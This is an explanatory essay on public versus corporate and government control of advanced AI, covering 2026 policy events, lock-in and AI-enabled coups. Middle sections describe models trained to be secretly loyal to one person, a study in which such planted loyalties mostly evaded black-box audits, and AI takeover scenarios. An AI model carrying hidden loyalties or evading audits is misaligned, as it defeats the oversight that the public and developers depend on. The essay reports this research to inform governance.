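# Democratic control over which futures advanced AI may bring about

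## What is being decided, and who decides it now

Advanced artificial intelligence means AI systems at or beyond the limit of what anyone can build today. A few companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable ones. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google and Meta. Their work points towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and then superintelligence, which would greatly outperform people at nearly all of it. Such systems could change economies, governments and daily life for generations. Under democratic control, the public would decide, directly or through representatives, which of those changes to allow. At present the developers make most of these decisions, and a handful of governments make some.

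### Realising a future

A trajectory is the long-run course of a technology and the society that uses it. An AI realises a future when building and using it brings about one trajectory and rules out others. This can happen without the AI having a plan, because people can bring it about themselves by building a system, handing it work and getting used to the arrangement.

Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, describe a future of this sort, in which AGI is better than most people at governing, that is, at designing, applying and enforcing rules. Schools, workplaces and the agencies that run health care, criminal justice and elections hand it some of that work. Because it performs well, people let it choose which tasks to take on, and later they let it set the priorities too. This happens without a machine rebellion or a vote to end self-government.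 People may keep a formal power to overrule the system, but Lazar and Pascal expect them not to use it. They argue that in manufacturing and algorithmic trading, automating a task and relying on a human to step in at the critical moment has failed.

In a second society with the same AGI system, the legislature lets agencies use it to draft rules and check figures but reserves every choice of priorities to people. Officials overrule the system often enough to stay in practice. Government there is slower and probably makes some mistakes that the system would have avoided, but the citizens still govern. The two societies have the same technology and differ only in what people decided along the way.

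Nobody knows how much depends on such decisions. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a working note on what happens once a company or country builds AGI, lists several possibilities. One is that not much happens, as bottlenecks slow further progress, competitors catch up and existing governments cope. Another is a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with those of the people it should serve. Some trajectories might also pass through lock-in, a point after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. If the public first took up the question after that point, it would have little left to decide.

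### Four decisions

People arguing about control of AI often conflate four decisions: whether to build more capable systems at all, how fast to build them, what the systems may do, and who controls them and receives the gains. Answering one does not settle the others. A country could want superintelligence but prefer that it take fifty years, or could welcome rapid progress provided that everyone shared the profits. Lazar and Pascal complained in 2024 that public debate covered only guardrails, the rules that limit harm from AI, and not whether people wanted AGI at all. They did not accept that its arrival was inevitable, and cited human cloning as a technology that societies had chosen to hold back.

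**Whether to build.** As of December 2026, developers make this decision. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman on 30 November, calls it imperative to continue building smarter AI but also asks for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, identifies two principles in the post, that the limits should evolve and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new threshold of capability. Downes thinks this amounts to no limits at all. That seems too quick, since the second principle does state a condition, but how much it would restrain developers depends on who sets the thresholds and who judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. In a related case, OpenAI is drafting the rules itself. Its *Towards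 safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues, and that the company is working on a framework to codify the practice.

The US government has so far declined to require permission to build advanced AI. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing them. Congress could go further. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, raises the option of compulsory pre-release testing and names a bill that would require it for some models.

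Competition largely sets the pace of AI development, and many of the competitors say they dislike it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own, because a company that slows alone risks falling behind. In July, 1,134 employees of the leading companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) soon counted more than 1,200 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

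Five weeks after the people building the systems asked government for the means to slow down, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety asked the companies to arrange it themselves. In a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers called on the companies to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" and wrote that coordinated initiatives of this kind were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Governments have signed international declarations on AI, but no worldwide body can order a developer to wait.

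Developers decide first, and in the most detail, what AI systems may do. They write the model rules, the documents that set out how their AI should behave, and they choose when to release a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the company's sequence from contained research to staff use to public release. In September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds, which CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* presents as the company's own choice.

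Governments have more control over this decision than over the first two. California has a Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union has a code of practice under its AI Act, and OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May explaining how its safety practices align with both. At the federal level in the United States, the June executive order set up a voluntary scheme. The government would identify "covered frontier models" by their ability to carry out cyber operations, and developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service noted that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part.

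Ten days after the order, officials compelled a company anyway, under a different power. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that a letter received on 12 June barred every foreign national, including the company's own foreign staff, from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could see no way to comply except by switching both off for all customers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes an official as saying that the administration had first tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. The legal basis was most likely the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security, a forum for legal analysis. That act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence, and the department had sent such letters fairly regularly about sales of chips and chip-making equipment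 to China.

Anthropic said the letter gave no specific reason. It believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a trick for getting round a model's safeguards, and it judged the example it saw too minor to justify a recall. The company had an obvious interest in that judgement. It also said government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that outsiders can follow.

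No such process had appeared by the autumn. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found it still unpublished on 10 September. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that it was still unpublished in mid-October and that outsiders could not tell which models it covered, and called the arrangement de facto licensing. Senators, meanwhile, were negotiating a bill that would write into law a power to block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also override the states' own AI laws. That would move part of this decision from the states to the federal government.

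Owners and investors mostly control AI systems and take the gains. Lazar and Pascal hold that once investors have put tens of billions of dollars into a company, the investors' interests determine its agenda, whatever its corporate structure. Their example is OpenAI, whose board had a public-interest mission but had to take Altman back within days of dismissing him in November 2023. Companies also have less visible control over users. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) points out that a person who spends months correcting and adapting one firm's system cannot take that accumulated context to a rival.

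Governments have a smaller part in this decision. Under the June order, federal officials and developers together choose the trusted partners who get early access to a powerful model. There is less to report on the gains than on anything else here. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* describes a plan for AGI companies to sell shares to the public. Some readers objected that the plan would legitimise the outsized stakes of founders and early investors, and one wanted to dilute or redistribute those stakes first. Open Forum's *Gods and demons*, written during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, quotes Altman calling for a debate on whether an elected government or unelected companies should have more power over advanced AI.

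### The basic forms of democracy

An elected government is only one way for a public to decide. In a representative democracy, citizens elect people who make decisions and answer for them at the next election, while in a direct democracy citizens vote on the questions themselves. Most countries that hold such direct votes use them alongside a parliament. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, treat the election of office-holders as the key moment of collective decision, but also count many others, from town hall meetings to nationwide referendums.

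Deliberative democracy concerns how people reach a decision, and it is compatible with either of those systems. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the view that good decisions come from public debate as well as from adding up preferences. Unlike a poll, which records what people already think, deliberation can change some people's minds by giving them evidence, opponents to argue with and time to think.

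A referendum is a popular vote on a law or proposal. A government may call one, a constitution may require one, or citizens may force one by collecting signatures. In a popular initiative, voters decide on a proposal that citizens, rather than the government, wrote and put on the ballot by collecting signatures. In both cases, voters answer yes or no to a text.

A citizens' assembly involves far fewer people. Organisers choose the members by lot, a method called sortition, and usually balance the group by age, sex, region and similar traits so that it resembles the population. The members hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. In a consultation, a government or company invites comments, and anyone can send them.

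### Public input and public control

Public input consists of views that a decision-maker collects and is free to ignore, whereas public control is the power to set the question, make the decision and have it carried out. AI companies have gathered a good deal of input, and Lazar and Pascal credit it with some noteworthy improvements but deny that it amounts to control. They argue that before anyone can accept input, somebody must already have decided that a matter is open, whom to ask about it, and what the answers may change. Whoever decides these things controls the agenda, and more input does not alter this because the same party sets the terms of each new round.

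Lazar and Pascal expect the public interest to conflict with investors' returns at several points, including how a company gathers and filters the data used to train a model. A company could sincerely consult thousands of people about how its chatbot should discuss religion without ever asking them about that data.

The line between consulting the public and letting it decide is not always sharp. A company might promise in advance to adopt whatever answer the public gives. The public would then make that one decision, but the company would still have chosen the question and could later withdraw the promise. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People (2026)* asks who takes part at which stage, which design decisions are open to them, and how their input affects the result. It separates these questions from alignment, the work of making an AI system act as people intend, and cites a scale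 of democratic involvement that runs from minimal consultation to substantive collective control.

Forms of democracy fall at different places on such a scale. In a popular initiative, citizens set the question and make the decision, though officials still have to carry it out. When a government calls a referendum, it usually writes the question. A citizens' assembly only provides input, however well it deliberates, unless a body with power has bound itself to act on the recommendations.

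It also matters whether the public's input goes to a government or a company. *Lost in Translation (2025)*, a comparison of official consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia, concludes that policymakers are not really listening to citizens' concerns. Citizens of those countries can at least vote against a government that ignores them, while chatbot users can only switch to another company's product. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence (2026)* finds that Anthropic explicitly says it decides the rules that govern how Claude behaves. The article describes a "political community deficit", meaning that no democratic body has the authority to determine such principles.

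Moving a decision from a company to a government does not by itself bring it under public control. In June 2026 US officials chose the question, decided it and enforced their decision within a day. Voters' only part was electing the president whose officials acted and the Congress that passed the 2018 act. The letter to Anthropic did not give voters the details they would have needed to judge whether the officials had used the power well.

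## How one actor could fix the future for everyone

People can usually undo a bad decision about technology. Voters can remove the officials behind the June letter to Anthropic, a rival can overtake a frontier developer, and every ruler eventually dies. Some researchers think advanced AI could remove these corrections, letting whoever was in charge at the time decide how everyone lived for thousands or even millions of years. They have to explain how an actor could keep power for that long, which no regime has ever done, and how it could become powerful enough to try.

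### What counts as lock-in

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) define a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a given moment if an extremely well-informed observer would have been notably uncertain about it before that moment and much less uncertain afterwards. They are most concerned about global value lock-in. This happens when powerful actors, who until then might have ended up with any of many different values, all come to hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely ever to adopt others.

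An older definition, from the philosopher Toby Ord, requires that key aspects of the future be almost impossible to change. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that this leaves out some of the clearest cases. A world dictator who could relax his control tomorrow, but never will, has also fixed the future. Finnveden and colleagues admit that the newer definition does not distinguish between a rash decision to freeze one person's current opinions and a thoughtful society whose views have stopped changing.

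MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", by which he means effects that could easily have gone otherwise, last for a good part of civilisation's lifetime, and change how good we should expect the future to be. For example, if either the United States or China became the world's sole dominant power, its government might change a great deal over the following centuries, but it could still matter enormously which country had become dominant.

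### Why no regime has lasted

Finnveden and colleagues list several things that have brought states down or changed their course. One is invasion. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Rulers also die, and their successors have different ideas. New technology helps some values spread at the expense of others, as the printing press helped Protestantism. Rebellions overthrow governments too, sometimes because the soldiers who could have stopped the rebels chose not to.

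It is unclear how much each of these matters. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues also cite, indicates that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years. Most dictators evidently lose power some other way first, so a cure for ageing would not by itself make a regime permanent.

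Some arithmetic shows how much longer a regime could last if it could deal with all of these threats at once. If its chance of falling is *p* each year, it survives *n* years with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The yearly risks below are made up for illustration.

| Yearly chance of falling | Survives a century | Survives a millennium | Survives a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
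| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | almost 0 |
| 0.00001% | 99.999% | 99.99% | 90% |

A regime with a 2% risk of ending each year would probably not last the century. If it cut that risk to 0.01%, it would probably last the next thousand years, but it would still almost certainly end within a million. To last that long, it would need a yearly risk of around one in ten million.

A regime would not have to start out that secure. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which a world government that is safe for ten years uses them to make itself safe for the next twenty, then uses those twenty to secure the following forty. Whether the regime lasts forever depends on how quickly its risk of collapse falls. If the risk is 10% at every stage, the regime has about a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, or more than 10,000 years, but it will eventually collapse. If the risk starts at 10% and halves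 at each stage, the regime has about an 81% chance of never collapsing.

### A constitution that enforces itself

AGI matters to these numbers because it could do the work that regimes now need people to do. MacAskill condenses the argument of *AGI and Lock-in* into four steps. He supposes that a single dominant power wants to keep some constitution permanently. This power could be a country, a company, an alliance or a world government.

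1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means of enforcement. The AGI might run the country outright, or every military and police robot might obey the constitution and defer to the AGI in disputes.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no fire, earthquake or bomb can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original from time to time to check the systems in daily use, which keep learning and might drift from their first goals.

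MacAskill compares the last step to a US Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them directly.

The copying is the easy part. If three copies of a record each have an independent 1% chance of an error in a given digit, a majority vote among them is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and this error rate falls exponentially as copies are added. Storing a mind also preserves the ability to answer new questions, which a text lacks. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral problem that a new technology has created, but a stored AGI could answer such questions because it would have talked through a huge number of edge cases with the people whose wishes it preserved.

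Drift is harder to prevent, because a system that acts in the world has to learn, and learning might change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting several fresh copies of the original system for each important decision, giving them the relevant information in different orders and having them debate it. Systems that have learned little can supervise systems that have learned a lot, and the institution can reset any system that does not need a long memory. If some argument reliably unsettled the AGI's judgement, the institution could forbid that argument. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy or technology altogether. Such a civilisation sounds miserable, but it could be very durable. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth because it is compatible with complete stagnation.

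They are less sure of other parts. They think the arguments about preserving information and resisting attack are solid, but say they cannot find and rule out every possible source of drift. The route also assumes that somebody can align an AGI. They suspect this is achievable with enough time, partly because an actor bent on lock-in would face an easier version of the problem. Human-level AI would be enough, an approximate match of values might suffice, and a dominant power could use slow and expensive methods because it would have no competitors. If alignment fails, they expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, which would also leave the public without control.

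*Demonstrating Restraint*, a 2026 paper on how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use an AI lead to trample on them, gives another reason to doubt the fourth step. Steering one AI system is difficult, and the paper predicts that making the same behaviour persist through many generations of successors would be harder, and a checker can only vet what it understands. The institution could stop improving its AI, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest, but only an actor without serious rivals can safely do so.

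### Long-lived rulers, designed successors and a single decision-maker

MacAskill adds several ways one actor could fix the future without a written constitution, including long life. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind to a computer, or train an AGI to imitate him closely, he could have staffed the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine might also extend the lives of biological rulers, though Sandberg's estimate suggests they would need protection from coups more than from old age.

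A regime could also design its future citizens. Most new minds after AGI will probably be artificial, and their makers will choose their preferences. Parents might eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. MacAskill therefore thinks a post-AGI dictatorship is unlikely to fit the usual picture of dystopia, in which people secretly hate their government. Its citizens would sincerely support it, and a ruler who knew they would never rebel would have no need to watch them.

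People might also lock in their own beliefs. Someone able to edit their own mind could make their faith in a religion or a party immune to any future evidence. They could also make themselves want never to undo the change, so that it would last. This matters for everyone else only if such people hold power for a very long time.

These mechanisms bind the whole world only if no outsider can disrupt them. A singleton would guarantee this. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the top can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. It need not be a tyranny, since a democratic world republic would count, as would a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise left people alone.

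Bostrom sees advantages in a good singleton, since it could end arms races and solve other problems that separate states cannot. He also thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually. He worries that if it goes bad, the whole civilisation will too. When a single state ruins itself today, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it or intervene, and reformers can point to somewhere better. None of this would be possible under a bad singleton.

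### How an actor could get that far

A ruler today depends on soldiers to obey, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI able to replace these people would remove that check. They mean systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Three features of such systems would make a coup easier, even in an established democracy.

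AI systems might be openly loyal to whoever leads the institution that uses them. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. A president could insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow presidential orders. An army worried about falling behind a foreign rival could then deploy the robots before anyone had decided how the robots should respond to an illegal order.

AI models could also be made secretly loyal to one person. A chief executive who had replaced the company's engineers with obedient AI could tell it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, until the army was using models that had it too. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) offers early evidence that outsiders would struggle to notice. Audits of test models with planted loyalties mostly failed, though checks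 on the training data did much better.

Finally, a few people might have capabilities that nobody else can use. Davidson and colleagues expect rising costs to leave fewer frontier projects, and automation to leave fewer people in charge of each. The early access that developers can give the US government under the June executive order is already a mild form of exclusive access. A few companies also dominate the hardware. According to Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Control by three competing companies is still very different from control by one person, and Stead and Hobbs count a concentration of power as extreme only if it also disempowers most people and becomes entrenched.

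The three features reinforce one another. In one hypothetical scenario from the coup report, the head of a US government superintelligence project replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. He then has it give AI systems secret loyalties too sophisticated for any outsider to detect. The army buys equipment built on these systems, and its robots eventually surround the White House on his orders.

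A coup leader would not need the whole army. In AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on a book by Naunihal Singh about coups. Soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side, so plotters try to convince them that the coup has already succeeded, traditionally by seizing the radio station. A coup can succeed if a tenth of the forces act and the rest stay put. Holding on to power afterwards is harder. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so much of society was dissatisfied and the country could not function without people's cooperation. A junta with enough capable AI might not need that cooperation.

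An elected leader could reach the same point gradually. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) notes that democracies now erode more often through executives expanding their own powers than through classic coups. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which went from a fairly healthy democracy to an authoritarian state as its leaders removed one check after another. AI would give such a leader officials who never leak or resign, and perhaps much better political advice than the opposition could get.

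In the interview, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, a number he called "very made up". He gives about the same figure for a takeover by AI itself. To reach his estimate, he supposed two uncertain steps at roughly 40% each, which multiplies to 16%, then wondered whether it should be higher because a company and a president offer separate routes. He thinks the obstacles to a plot are mostly practical. Executives may balk at something so egregious, and a plotter would have to control the hundreds of different AI systems that a real army will contain. He thinks the risk is much larger in countries that are already autocratic, such as China and Russia. Davidson and colleagues believe that safeguards could make the risk very low if work on them starts early enough.

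In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether the leading country could take over the world just by growing its economy. In his model, AGI lets an economy turn its output into more labour, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The leader's share therefore keeps rising until it produces more than 99% of world output. But other countries could pool their economies through trade, so the leader would need to start with over half of world output. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks an AI lead could plausibly take it past half, noting that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. He also says that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

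### Would the effects wash out?

MacAskill argues that what someone sets up this century could still be in place in a thousand years, and that the fall of past empires, religions and constitutions is weaker evidence against this than many people think. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, then settles in one slot. History could settle too, if death, invasion, rebellion and new inventions are what kept it moving and technology can remove each of them. He guesses that about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future might be will disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover.

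That reply shows only that the turbulence could end. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably argues that concentrated power does not by itself imply permanent disempowerment, and that anyone predicting that outcome has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. The self-enforcing constitution provides such an explanation in theory, but it applies only to an actor that has solved alignment and has no serious rival, and nobody is in that position today.

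Such an actor would also have to want to fix the future. Finnveden and colleagues accept that perhaps almost no one would build an institution whose goals they could not later change themselves. MacAskill is less reassured by history, citing Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect was gone from Europe. Even well-meaning people could convince themselves that lock-in is justified, because leaving the future open means accepting some risk that fascists will one day run it.

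### Would rivals keep the future open?

If several powers stay strong enough to resist one another, none can impose a constitution on the rest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner of an AI race could completely dominate the losers. By contrast, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of mere months could be decisive if AI begins to improve itself very quickly.

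Davidson considers the spread of ideas the best objection to his argument that one country could outgrow the rest of the world, because followers can copy what a leader had to invent. If American companies sold AGI services abroad, German factories would soon be building the new robots, and Germany would have the know-how. Stopping this would take a large, coordinated effort that made the whole world poorer, including the United States. He expects a democratic United States to be too divided, and too attached to trade and its allies, to attempt it, whereas a dictator might. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that ideas would stop leaking once AI had replaced the human staff, since there would be no employees or human spies to pass them on. Even a small country with a big enough head start could then extend its lead. Nobody can test either claim yet, but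 if Davidson is right, preventing a coup in the leading country would also do a lot to keep the rest of the world independent.

Relying on rivalry between states to keep the future open is dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if states believe AGI will let its owner dominate everyone, they have a reason to start a war before a rival gets it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis and might tempt some of them to hand nuclear launch decisions to AI. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions. The superpowers worked out procedures for managing nuclear risk over decades, but no equivalent exists for AI more advanced than people.

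Rivalry doesn't guarantee change either. MacAskill describes a world in which defence is so much easier than attack that no one can conquer anyone else. Whoever held territory and resources at the start of this period would keep them indefinitely, and each government could lock in its own system at home. Two powers could also bind each other permanently with a treaty that AGI enforced.

Dividing power within a country has limits too. Governments have long split their armed forces to make coups harder. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that splitting control of computing helps only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) examined systems already in use, including number-plate readers and facial-recognition vans. It found that fragmented systems can support authoritarian practices just as centralised ones do, and that they evade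 oversight because they are scattered.

### Majorities can lock in their values too

Unlike most of these scenarios, lock-in can happen without a coup or a dictator. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on new generations who do not simply inherit their parents' views. If ordinary parents and companies could choose the next generation's values, they might choose their own, and the prevailing morality would become permanent. If people in 1800 had been able to do this, their morality might still prevail today. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper set around 2049, describes governing systems that still pursue the values of 2026 after the population's values have changed.

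A public can also lose options through habit. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that as people come to rely on AI at work, in the army and at home, they will immediately lose more if it is restrained, and many voters may sincerely want development to continue. The society that Lazar and Pascal imagine loses its options in much the same way. Job losses or misuse of AI could instead turn voters against further development.

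Majority support therefore does not prevent lock-in, whether or not a majority has the right to choose it. It matters more which changes the arrangement still allows. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good to have an institution that is stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting. A state could make revolution impossible and still let its citizens vote the system out. But they see a difficulty if the institution must stay in power, obey the people and leave their beliefs alone. If a new technology led the people to want to replace the institution, it would have to give up one of the three.

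## The case for and against letting the public decide

Majorities can make mistakes, and with advanced AI they might make permanent ones, so letting the public decide needs a defence. Some arguments are about who has the right to decide, and these would hold even if the public sometimes chose badly. Others are about who would choose best. Someone can consistently think that experts would make better decisions about AI and still deny that they have the right to make them for everyone else.

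### Consent to risk

The simplest argument starts from a rule that most people accept in ordinary life.

1. Nobody may impose a grave risk on other people without their consent.
2. Building superintelligence would impose such a risk on everyone alive.
3. Most people have not consented.
4. So nobody may build it yet.

Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, an opinion piece, compares AI companies to a fertiliser maker announcing that its new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would rush to stop such a firm. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) gives the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would still bear her share of the risk.

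Bostrom and his co-authors draw a milder conclusion from her case. They think fairness requires giving her a share of the benefits too if things go well. More generally, they want policymakers to consider making people who create a risk compensate others for the chance of harm, especially when the victim would be dead and so could not be paid afterwards. But the girl could be paid without being asked, and she might prefer to have neither the risk nor the payment.

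Taken literally, the consent rule is too strict, because it gives each of eight billion people a veto and would have forbidden the first cars. Waiting could also harm people without their consent. Bostrom and colleagues point out that superintelligence might lead to medicine that stops ageing, in which case some people alive today would die because of a delay. A vote does not secure everyone's consent either, because the losing side has not agreed. The argument is more plausible if a collective decision can count as permission, as campaigners assume when they call for a ban on superintelligence until the public agrees to it. But its defenders then have to explain why a majority may accept a risk on a minority's behalf.

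Consent could also lose its meaning. Bostrom and colleagues describe a "super-persuader", an AI system that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. They suggest that in a world with such systems, a person's agreement might count only if she had a qualified AI adviser or an "AI guardian" had approved the deal. That is a reason to ask the public before such systems exist.

### A say for everyone affected

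A related argument requires less than consent. It is that people should have a say in decisions that greatly change their lives, and that since superintelligence would greatly change everyone's life, everyone should have a say in whether and how it comes about. Sam Altman once seemed to agree. In a 2016 interview quoted by Truthdig, he said OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board. He also said that if he were an outsider, he would be asking why the people involved got to decide what happened to him. According to Truthdig, OpenAI never carried out the plan.

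In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the philosopher Jason Brennan (2011) denies that being subject to power gives anyone a right to share in it. A vote gives people a say over others as well as over themselves. In a country of *n* voters, each holds 1/*n* of the power over everybody else, and Brennan thinks he may reasonably ask why any fellow citizen should be even 1/*n*th of his boss. The question is fair, but someone will make decisions about superintelligence that bind everyone, and taking the vote away from the public would give that power to fewer people. Brennan therefore needs a further argument that some people should hold more of it than others, and the one he gives is about competence.

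Bostrom and colleagues raise a different doubt. People value political participation because it brings in information and makes many interests count, and sometimes for its own sake. A superintelligent system might know more than the whole public and infer what people want from their behavior, which would weaken the case for asking them. Bostrom and colleagues offer this as an example of a norm that would need re-examining, not as a prediction. Such a system would be extremely good at collecting public input, but people would still have no power to make it act on what it had learned or to correct it when it had misread them.

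The idea that everyone affected should have a say also counts against national votes:

1. A decision needs the participation of the people it greatly affects.
2. Most of the people whom superintelligence would affect live abroad or are not yet born.
3. So no national electorate can authorise it for them.

An American referendum on advanced AI would leave out about 96% of the people alive. This is a serious objection to a vote to go ahead. It is a weaker objection to a vote to wait, which leaves foreigners and later generations more of their own choices, although they too would miss any cures that were delayed. The objection supports a wider electorate, or limits on what any electorate may do to outsiders. It does not justify the present arrangement, in which a company deciding alone leaves out even more people.

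Widening the electorate also creates problems. Bostrom and colleagues consider what would happen if digital minds, meaning AI systems with morally important interests, could vote. Such minds could copy themselves and outvote everyone else. A democracy would have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new ones, or let voting power go to whoever could pay for the most copies. One solution is to make each new being share its creator's vote, so that a family of copies never gains influence by growing.

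### Unchecked power in kind hands

The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks something would be wrong even if the company controlling superintelligence treated everyone well. In an interview with Persuasion, he traces his view to the Roman republic, where being free meant having no master, and recalls the image of a slave whose master is kind. Such a slave might never suffer interference, but only because the master chooses not to interfere.

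1. A person is unfree if someone else can interfere in their life at will, whether or not they ever do.
2. Whoever controlled superintelligence without any outside check could interfere at will in anyone's life.
3. So everyone else would be unfree, however kindly the controller behaved.

If this is right, good rules for a model are not enough while the company that wrote them can change them on its own. The same applies to a government, or to an AI system that rules well. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) includes freedom from this kind of domination in its test for government by an AI far more capable than people.

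Some philosophers think that freedom is the absence of interference, so a kind master's slave is free for now, though in danger. Even on that view, the danger matters, because the master may change his mind or leave the slave to a crueller heir, and a regime that lasts for thousands of years has a long time to go bad.

A harder objection is that a majority can also dominate people, if 51% of voters may do whatever they like to the other 49%. Pettit's answer, as Rost summarises it, is that state power avoids domination only when citizens share control over it equally. For that, the losers of a vote need courts, rights and another chance to win, so Pettit's argument supports a constitutional democracy better than it supports a single vote on superintelligence.

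### Oppressive majorities

Opponents of public choice can argue that majorities should not control superintelligence, because majorities sometimes wrong minorities and superintelligence would let them do so thoroughly and perhaps forever. Brennan imagines voters who choose a white candidate over a black one purely out of racism, imposing that ruler on the reasonable minority and on children and resident foreigners who had no vote.

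One remedy is to limit what a majority can decide. Brennan mentions the option of putting many matters in a constitution, out of voters' reach. Bostrom and colleagues give a reason voters might agree to such limits. They think most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. The expected number of lives is the same, but losing control of one's own life would do a person much more harm than gaining control of nine others would do them good. While nobody knows who will win, nearly everyone has a reason to want guaranteed rights. That reason weakens as the winners become obvious, so it would be better to agree on the limits early.

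Taking the decision away from the majority means giving it to some minority, and small groups with great power also have a poor record.

### Are many heads better than a few?

The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (2012) that democracy is a good way to get the right answer.

1. How well a group solves problems depends more on its cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how members see, interpret and predict things, than on each member's ability.
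2. Including more people tends to add such diversity.
3. So, other things equal, an inclusive group decides better than a small group of clever people.

Her example is the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which one juror's vague doubt starts a discussion. The other jurors add details they had noticed, and together they reach a sound verdict that none of them would have reached alone.

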